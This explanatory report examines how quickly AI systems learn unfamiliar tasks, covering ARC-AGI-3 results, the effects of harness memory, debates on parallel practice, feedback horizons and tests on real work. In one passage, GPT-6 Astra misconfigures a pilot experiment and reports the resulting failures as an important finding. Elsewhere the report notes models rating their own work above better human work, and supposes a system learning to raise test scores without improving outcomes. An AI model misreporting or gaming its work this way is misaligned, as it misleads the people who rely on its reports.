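If developers have to build tasks and tests for each new field, a general system can learn new work only as fast as they build them. A model that could work out an unfamiliar task while doing it, with no change to its weights, would avoid that delay. Games without instructions are a convenient test of this ability. Between March and September 2026, models went from failing almost completely on ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of this kind, to needing fewer moves than people.

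### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The test comes from an idea that François Chollet published in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice or by building in enough knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, it is the average, over a range of tasks, of

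skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising to a task is harder the further the task departs from what the system has already seen. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, but it had 44 million games of experience, so it does badly by this measure. Someone who plays sensible chess after one afternoon does much better.

The formula is hard to apply to a language model because there is no agreed way to measure how much the model already knew. Chollet's tests are meant to avoid this problem by using tasks that need very little knowledge. The first two versions, from 2019 and 2025, show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The third version uses games, so the player also has to look for the evidence.

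### Games with no stated rules or goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

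The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on very general expectations, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. This kind of knowledge also helped people most in the experiments with disguised video games. To keep the games different from one another, the team checked whether a program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both games. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

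ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested 135 games on 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes.

The foundation's human score of 100% means that some people can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored only 48%.

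Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are private, and the foundation made them harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. It uses half of them to test commercial models and half for an annual contest.

### How the score works

ARC Prize describes the aim as measuring how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy. It does this by counting actions. For each level that a model finishes,

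level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions for people who finished that level on their first encounter with the game. If that is 20 actions and the model takes 40, the model scores (20/40)², or 25%. An unsquared ratio would give it 50%. The foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions, since it would then score only about 4% for the level.

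Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that completes only the first three levels cannot score above 6/15, or 40%. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the human figure, but its score for each game is capped at 100%.

A model's score can therefore differ from the share of games it wins. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human median would score about 63%. A model that matched people on the first of five levels in every game, then failed the second, would score 6.7%.

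### Scores from March to December 2026

The best model at the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 0.5%, far less than it would have earned by matching people on the easy first levels alone. (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* gave an even lower figure for the best AI, 0.26%.)

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from that spring failed. They often noticed what an action did on the screen but didn't infer a general rule from it. Sometimes they mistook the game for one they knew from training. They could also finish a level without understanding why they had won, so finishing it didn't prepare them for the next one.

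The scores then rose quickly. The foundation has run some models twice, once with its standard software and once with software that keeps the model's reasoning between requests.

| Model | Results published | Standard software | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November and December | 70.3% | 100% |
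| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on 18 November. The last three rows come from the foundation's annual results of 4 December, as summarised in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

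News reports in September often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did this and notes that the two models had used different software. With the same software, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

Even that comparison assumes that the standard software stayed the same, and the foundation's descriptions of it differ slightly. According to the April instructions, the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn. In September, the foundation wrote that the software lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Both could describe the same program, since a model can put notes in its reply, but the software may also have changed. If it did, some of the rise from July to September came from the software, though the change is unlikely to explain most of an eightfold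 increase.

The rise in scores shows progress between successive models. The number of actions a model takes is a better measure of how fast it learns. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that in a run with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average. The human median excludes people who never finished the level, so these figures slightly understate the model's advantage.

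### Why memory mattered so much

In July, OpenAI's engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on small puzzle games. They found two causes of the low score in the standard software.

First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. If the model pressed a key, saw a wall slide aside and worked out that the key controls the wall, that conclusion was gone by the next turn unless the model had written it in its reply. The model could still see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but had to work out the game again from that list before every move.

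Second, the software deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold about 42 screens at most. By the fourth level, a model could easily have had no record left of how it solved the first.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its commercial service. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Neither gives the model any advice about games. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much as before.

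According to The Decoder, the foundation answered that official scores exclude company-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, the foundation began publishing scores both with and without these settings.

ARC Prize also varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before each move. TNW gives the result in the last row.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Reasoning preserved |
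|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| None | | 96.7% |

Reasoning more on each turn could partly make up for the model losing its earlier reasoning, but it made little difference when the model kept that reasoning. More reasoning also made each run cheaper, because the model solved the games in fewer moves.

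The score with preserved reasoning is the better guide to how fast a general system would learn a job, because people keep their thoughts between moves and no employer would switch this setting off. But the difference between the scores with and without it also shows how much in-context learning depends on what the software keeps. A summary that works for a few hundred moves may drop something that matters after six months in a job.

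### Writing the rules down as a program

Other teams got high scores by giving a model a method as well as a memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe software called Schema, which has a model work somewhat like a physicist:

1. The model decides which coloured cells form objects and which of their properties to track.
2. It writes a program that predicts how those objects will change after each action.
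3. It checks the program against the moves it has already made and corrects any wrong predictions.
4. It searches for a winning plan inside the program, then carries out the plan in the real game.

EfficientZero also planned using its own model of an Atari game, but it stored that model in network weights and needed nearly two hours of play to train them. A system that writes rules as code can infer a rule from a single observation and correct it after one contrary observation.

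On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard software, 38.3% with memory and 95.35% with Schema. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because when the model scored below 80 on a game, the team reran that game with higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, while the human testers had one attempt.

Schema's designers had also seen the kind of game it would play. Some of the skill in such a system comes from the people who designed its method, and they may not have foreseen what the next task requires. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an example in which a Duke University team built software around Claude Opus 4.6 using three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

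GPT-6 Astra seems to need less of this help. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules by itself and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Schema's designers had to build something close to this around earlier models.

A full record of past play may matter more than the form in which a model writes its theory. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, cites research in which a model kept its history in an external log and looked up only the parts it needed. The model scored about as well as Schema with between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the foundation's 2026 paper prize, also let a model use code to search its complete history.

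### General models and specialised learners

*Reason to Play* (May 2026) compared reasoning models with people and with standard reinforcement learning programs. The reasoning models learned games in about as many steps as people did. The standard programs needed 10 to 100 times more.

An early contest on ARC-AGI-3 fits this pattern. The winner in August 2025 used reinforcement learning to train a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored as widely as possible to find a winning combination. It scored 12.58%, far more than general models scored at the launch seven months later, though they had far surpassed it by September 2026.

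A general model learns these games about as quickly as a person or faster. This strengthens the case against treating DQN and AlphaStar as evidence that general AI will learn slowly.

ARC-AGI-3 measures only the first encounter with each game. Learn2Play Bench (October 2026) measures improvement over repeated episodes, which is closer to how people get good at a job. A model might work out a game in 30 moves but play it no better on the hundredth attempt, while a slower starter keeps improving. An employer should care more about improvement with practice if the job needs an expert, and more about the first encounter if it needs a beginner's competence by the end of the first morning.

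### Had the models practised for the test?

The games are new to a model only if its developer did not train it on very similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that training of this kind had already spoiled the two earlier tests. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer and train on the reasoning that worked. As evidence, the paper cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the right colour names for the numbers in ARC puzzles although nobody had told it that the puzzles came from ARC.

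A developer could do the same with puzzle games, and no one could tell from the score alone. GPT-6 Astra's low number of actions would then partly reflect long practice at similar games. That would make the result less relevant to new professions, because someone would have to arrange similar practice for each one.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The foundation made its private games unlike the public ones, so practice on imitations of the public games should help less. General models have also done well at games with quite different formats. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. (It is a sequel, though, so the model had probably read a good deal about the original.)

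In April, the foundation had made a stronger claim in its paper, that reasoning models do well only in fields they know enough about and where a computer can measure correctness exactly, and that they were still far from adapting efficiently to new fields. GPT-6 Astra's results five months later are strong evidence against this, unless puzzle games had become another field that models are trained on. Someone could test that by commissioning games in a completely different format after a model's release and comparing its first attempts with people's. The foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, which Faisal says is aimed at creating new ideas.

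### What a low action count leaves out

Between moves, a model can reason at length, write programs and simulate thousands of moves, and none of this counts as an action in the score. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each success, or at most about $21 a game.

This cost varies. Entrants in the foundation's annual contest must run their systems offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. If a run covers 55 games, the number in each private set, that is about ten minutes a game, not much longer than a person takes. The model learns each game only through its context and files where it records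 confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. But the system around the model was built for this contest, unlike GPT-6 Astra's.

Ignoring computation is also reasonable for some purposes. In cooking or medicine, gathering feedback takes much longer than computing an update, so a system that uses more computation to take fewer actions would save the most time where sceptics expect learning to be slowest.

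It would save that time only if a few actions were enough, and in these games they are. Buntz reports that the foundation itself cautions that the games are bounded and deterministic. If pressing a key opens a door once, it will do so every time in the same position, so a single trial can establish a rule. Most practical work gives noisier results. If one treatment cures 50% of patients and another cures 60%, a trial needs about 390 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Even a system that reasoned perfectly would have to wait for results from most of those patients, unless it already had information that favoured one treatment.

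The games also give quick feedback, which a new manager doesn't get. One public game takes people fewer than five actions on its first level and about 50 on its sixth, and the player knows at once whether a level is over. Unlike a new manager, the player can also think without the situation changing and can recover from a bad move by restarting the level.

The ARC-AGI-3 score also omits prior training. It counts only experience of the game, whereas Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience. GPT-6 Astra needed few actions in each game, but only after long earlier training, so it is unclear whether the model is more intelligent than the testers in Chollet's sense. The answer matters less for forecasting how soon the model could do a new job.

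Success on the games doesn't guarantee success at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

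## Whole occupations: whether years of practice can be compressed

A chef or a surgeon needs years to become good at the job. Some of that time goes to lectures and books, which a language model covers during pretraining. The rest is practice: trying something, seeing how it turns out and adjusting. Forecasts of how fast a general system would learn a profession depend heavily on how much it could shorten this practice.

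### The argument from sequential practice

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance that someone will find a way for AI to learn faster than people by 2043, assuming that suitable algorithms exist by then. This is one of ten factors that they multiply to get a 0.4% chance of AI that does nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. Raising this factor to 100% would increase the result only to 1%.

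They imagine a child who grows up strapped to a chair, able only to watch and listen to recordings. They doubt that such a child could stand up, walk away and go to college. If AI needed as much practice as people do, up to about 30 years, and the necessary algorithms and chips arrived just before 2043, AI chemists and lawyers would be ready in about 2073.

Faster computers would not help much, as in the soufflé example, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some shortcuts. A cook who wants to compare many ratios of ingredients can test them all at once, since no test depends on another. They describe a skill as a tree of smaller skills, where a learner can work on many branches at the same time but has to learn the skills along each long branch in order.

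They describe three ways round the problem:

- Developers could build realistic simulations of each job.
- They could collect huge numbers of recordings of people at work, perhaps with cameras or body sensors.
- Many robots could practise at once and update a shared model.

They thought that at least one of these would have to succeed spectacularly, and that 40% might be too high. One reason was that programs trained by self-play had beaten programs that only imitated recorded games. That is true of AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaStar depended heavily on human games.

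Language models are a bigger problem for this argument. During pretraining, a model is in much the same position as the child in the chair, yet it learns to write and program. It does not learn to cook, so the argument is still reasonable for physical work.

The 30-year delay would also happen only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a company could train one AI to the level of a chemistry degree, copy it, and have each copy study a different speciality.

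### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky about AlphaGo, disputed the 40%. He pointed out that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and that an adult can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours. Even an AI that learned at human speed would therefore have time to spare if it started early enough.

Christiano's main argument was that a company can run tens of thousands of copies of a system and pool what they learn. He thought it extremely likely that 10,000 copies would cut the elapsed time at least tenfold, which would turn 20 to 30 years into two or three. He also estimated, as mentioned earlier in connection with driving, that existing methods might need about 10,000 successive rounds of learning, which would take about 14 months at an hour each.

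For research and office work, he didn't think copies were necessary. If an AI thinks ten times as fast as a person, and the software it works with can also run ten times faster, the AI can get 20 years of experience in two years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that evolution never shortened human childhood despite strong selection pressure to do so. Christiano answered that evolution provides no evidence about parallel learning. This seems right, because no animal can split into copies and then merge what the copies learned.

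Sanders agreed with nearly all of this. He explained that the 40% reflected a late start: slow practice would be no obstacle if the algorithms had existed in 2023, but if they arrived in 2038, only about four years would be left. He still doubted that copies could make up for slow and expensive real-world feedback in areas such as self-driving and teaching swimming. He found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming teacher by trial and error on thousands of children at once, though he said this might be a failure of his imagination. He could imagine an AI first becoming excellent at AI research and then transferring its understanding to teaching children to swim.

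Christiano conceded that AI was much worse than people at learning quickly, and said he expected it to transform the economy before it caught up. Sanders conceded that he saw no insurmountable barrier, and that the step would be much easier than he had forecast if early general systems needed very little experience. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games are some evidence that they will need little.

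Christiano's figure of 14 months depends on how many rounds of learning an occupation takes and how long the learner waits for feedback in each round. Both numbers are uncertain for any whole occupation.

| Wait in each round | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Under 2 hours | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 4 days | 14 months |
| 1 day | 3 months | 27 years |
| 1 month | 8 years | 830 years |

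He thought it hard to find a physical task that gives no useful feedback within an hour. That is plausible for most of what a bricklayer does, since a crooked wall is obvious at once. But the bricklayer may not find out until winter whether the wall lets in damp.

The estimate of 10,000 rounds may be too high, because it is extrapolated from reinforcement learning programs, many of which began with no relevant knowledge. A system that already knows a lot about cooking might need only the 100 rounds in the middle column. It could then wait a day for each result and still finish in three months.

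### How much time extra copies can save

McCandlish and colleagues derived a formula for how far parallel practice can replace sequential practice. A learner bases each update on a batch of examples, and the batch gives only an estimate of how the weights should change. If the batch is small, chance differences between the examples make the estimate poor. If it is very large, the estimate is already close to perfect, so more examples barely improve it. The progress from one update is

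best possible progress / (1 + C/B)

where B is the number of examples in the batch and C is the critical batch size, at which an update achieves half the best possible progress.

Suppose that a learner with perfect estimates would need Smin updates. With real batches it makes less progress each time, so the number of updates it needs is

S = Smin × (1 + C/B)

The total number of examples, E, is S × B. This equals Emin × (1 + B/C), where Emin is Smin × C, the fewest examples that would ever be enough. Combining the two equations gives

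(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

| Batch size | Sequential steps | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 times the minimum | 1.1 times the minimum |
| Critical | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| 100 times critical | 1.01 times | 101 times |

Using eleven times the minimum experience therefore brings the number of steps to within 10% of its minimum, but no amount of experience can bring it below that minimum.

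A hypothetical robot cook might need at least 100 training steps, with a critical batch size of 20 soufflés and one hour per round. With a single oven, it would need 2,100 rounds, or almost three months of continuous baking. With 200 ovens, it would need 110 hours and 22,000 soufflés. With a million ovens, it would still need just over 100 hours. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that there is a limit, but in this example the minimum time is about a twentieth of what one robot would need alone.

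The critical batch size tends to be larger for more complex tasks, and it grows as the learner improves. Batches of several thousand steps were effective in simple Atari games, while a program learning Dota 2 could use more than a million. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that complex tasks need larger batches because results depend more on chance and it is harder to tell which action caused them. Both are true of most jobs. This supports Christiano's view, because copies can then take over more of the work.

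The minimum number of updates can still be fairly high. OpenAI Five needed about 40% as many updates with batches eight times larger, and by this formula no batch size could have cut the number below about 31% of the original. In another experiment, an image network that used its entire training set for every update still needed 3,000 updates, down from 117,000.

McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation makes unfounded assumptions, but the resulting formula predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on the eight kinds of task they tested. Applying it to a profession is speculative because all of those tasks had plentiful examples. A hospital might see only three patients a year with a given condition, however many copies of the system are available to treat them.

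The formula also doesn't account for lessons that build on one another. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI modelled on the human brain might learn, imagined ten copies of a model with the abilities of an eight-year-old. One reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether, after an hour, a single model could combine everything the ten had learned.

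Machine learning often does something similar, because one batch can mix examples from unrelated subjects. Byrnes was cautiously optimistic that it would also work for a brain-like system if the subjects were different enough and the copies merged often. But a student has to learn multiplication before exponents, and exponents before advanced mathematics. Byrnes didn't know whether pooling would reduce 30 years of experience to 15 years or to two.

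### When feedback takes a year

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, made slow feedback a central part of a 2020 estimate of how much computing transformative AI would need. In her model, a system of a given size needs a certain number of feedback signals, and each signal takes one feedback horizon to arrive:

experience needed = number of signals × feedback horizon

A year contains about 31.5 million seconds, so if the number of signals stays the same, moving from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon multiplies the experience needed by about 30 million.

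Suppose a system needs 10 billion signals. If each takes one second, that is 317 years of experience, which a million copies could gather in under three hours. If each takes a year, the same million copies would need 10,000 years.

This calculation gives a reason to doubt that a method that works for quick tasks will work equally well for slow ones. But it assumes that the system learns everything from signals of one length, whereas language models learn most of what they know from predicting the next token, which gives immediate feedback, and then practise on longer problems. If a system needed only 100 signals with a one-year horizon after all its other training, 100 copies could collect them in one year, although the system would then get only one chance to act on them.

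Many long jobs also consist of shorter ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra observes that several programmers can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before. People can split a month-long project, and they nearly always split work that takes several years. She concludes that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long. A mathematician spending a year struggling with one conjecture might be an exception.

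Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into smaller pieces will work completely. People do better work when they understand the whole project, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't understand the whole might itself take two months.

Her argument is about doing long projects. Learning to do them also requires feedback on each part, and that feedback has to predict the final result. A programmer can test a website's payment page within a day, and a working page is useful in itself. A head teacher can find out by Friday whether pupils remember Monday's lesson, but this is only a rough guide to whether a new curriculum will help them in ten years. A system trained on Friday's tests would learn quickly, but it might learn to raise test scores without learning which curriculum helps pupils in the long run.

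### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before models usually fail. It takes a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and finds or estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

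Here t is the time a person needs for a task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 90% of three-hour tasks and 10% of 243-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026, when it was measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

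At that pace, horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years. But the pace measures progress between successive models, not how long any of them took to learn. Time horizons also measure a different length of time from the one in Cotra's model. A program that takes a person 27 hours to write may give its author feedback every few seconds, whenever a test passes or fails. Growth in time horizons is good evidence that models can carry out long tasks with frequent feedback, but weaker evidence that they can learn from results that take months to arrive.

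The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the wide variation in how fast people work would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least certain for long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

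*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent growth from 1 hour to 27 hours is above this range, so it is probably a more reliable sign of progress than some of the earlier growth.

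Cotra, who now works at METR, has had trouble predicting these figures. In January 2026, her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated that a new model had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error spanning 5 to 66 hours, and in March she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first guess, though the new tasks were harder and the two scales may not match.

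AI models progress more slowly on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

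### Tests on real work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A two-hour task in METR's set is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project well might be much faster. So a model with a time horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily take over 27 hours of an employee's work.

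In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decided what to work on and which results to pursue.

Two months later, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows that the results varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

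On the simplified curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks. The 46% is well below that, and closer to what a model with a horizon of about three hours would achieve. The comparison is rough, because the systems were not necessarily the same and researchers may have handed over unusually hard tasks. Still, it suggests that real work can be several times harder for a model than a self-contained task of the same length.

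Quick feedback doesn't fully explain which tasks went well. An engineer can usually test code by running it, yet agents did worst at one kind of coding. One possible reason is that this code has to fit a large system, which a human engineer gets to know over months on the job but the agents didn't know well.

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in October. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. An employee who handed in work of that quality would have to redo it.

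The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many of Epoch AI's charts to copy. But it had become reliable enough at basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

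Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% in the November round and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

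The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. A writer without an editor can still improve by noticing that someone else's draft is better, but a model that can't recognize better work needs a person to point out the difference. Extra copies of the model don't help if they all make the same misjudgement. METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests a similar weakness. Models may therefore learn slowly in some fields where feedback seems easy to get, because only a skilled person can provide it.

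Both organisations employ researchers who work at computers, and their results say little about how soon AI could learn nursing or plumbing.

### Learning on the job

All of these tests measure a model on its first attempt at a task. Most employees are not very useful on their first day either, but they improve. Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the models of the time could not, and that this was a major obstacle to using them in place of staff. He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays once and leaves at the first mistake, and the next has only written notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first try.

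Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, took a related view in an interview with Patel that year. He suggested thinking of a superintelligent system as an extremely able and eager 15-year-old who doesn't yet know how to do any job. A company would release it and let it learn each job by trial and error. On this view, how fast the system learns after its release matters more than its skill on the first day.

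Copies would then be a great advantage. If one copy learned accounting while another learned surgery, and a single model could absorb both skills, that model would eventually know how to do every job any copy had done. Patel thought this could lead to very rapid growth even if the system never improved its own design.

Steven Byrnes thinks that many people who expect language models to become general AI tend to describe a research project when asked how such an AI would learn to run a restaurant. A developer would collect emails and files from many successful owners and train a model on them, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners don't learn the trade this way. Byrnes objects that such a project is often slow or expensive, and that it is impossible if the records don't exist.

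A critic replied that the difference would hardly affect how fast AI advances. People learning hard tasks would also benefit from building their own training material, and they would do it more often if thousands of others could use what one person learned. A developer can justify spending $50 million on a simulated restaurant if it plans to run 10,000 real ones. The critic also expected that sufficiently capable systems wouldn't need such a simulation to learn a job as easy as running a restaurant.

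The critic's point about cost is convincing for large occupations, but weaker for the many jobs that few people do and for knowledge that differs between workplaces. No simulator will include the fact that one supplier delivers late on Mondays, for example, so a system can learn such things only after it starts work.

A deployed model can already do some of this by keeping notes. In the 2026 results on unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra did far better when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, which shows that this approach works over short periods. These results weaken Patel's saxophone comparison for tasks where a model can put what it learned into words, but not by much for skills that people find hard to describe, such as judging when dough has been kneaded enough.

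The alternative is to keep updating the weights after release. This could store skills that notes can't, but training on new material can damage older abilities. Simple self-play in StarCraft has the same problem. A company would also have to check each updated version before trusting it with customers. If each check took a week, the system could improve at most 52 times a year, no matter how much experience its copies gained in between.

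Suppose a thousand copies of an AI each run a restaurant and share what they learn every night. In a year they gather 365,000 evenings of experience, more than any human owner gets in a lifetime. That should be plenty for learning how much fish to buy or how many waiters to schedule. But the copies get only 365 chances to try something, see the result and try again, and they go through only one winter. For a decision such as whether to sign a ten-year lease, they would have to rely on what earlier owners had learned.
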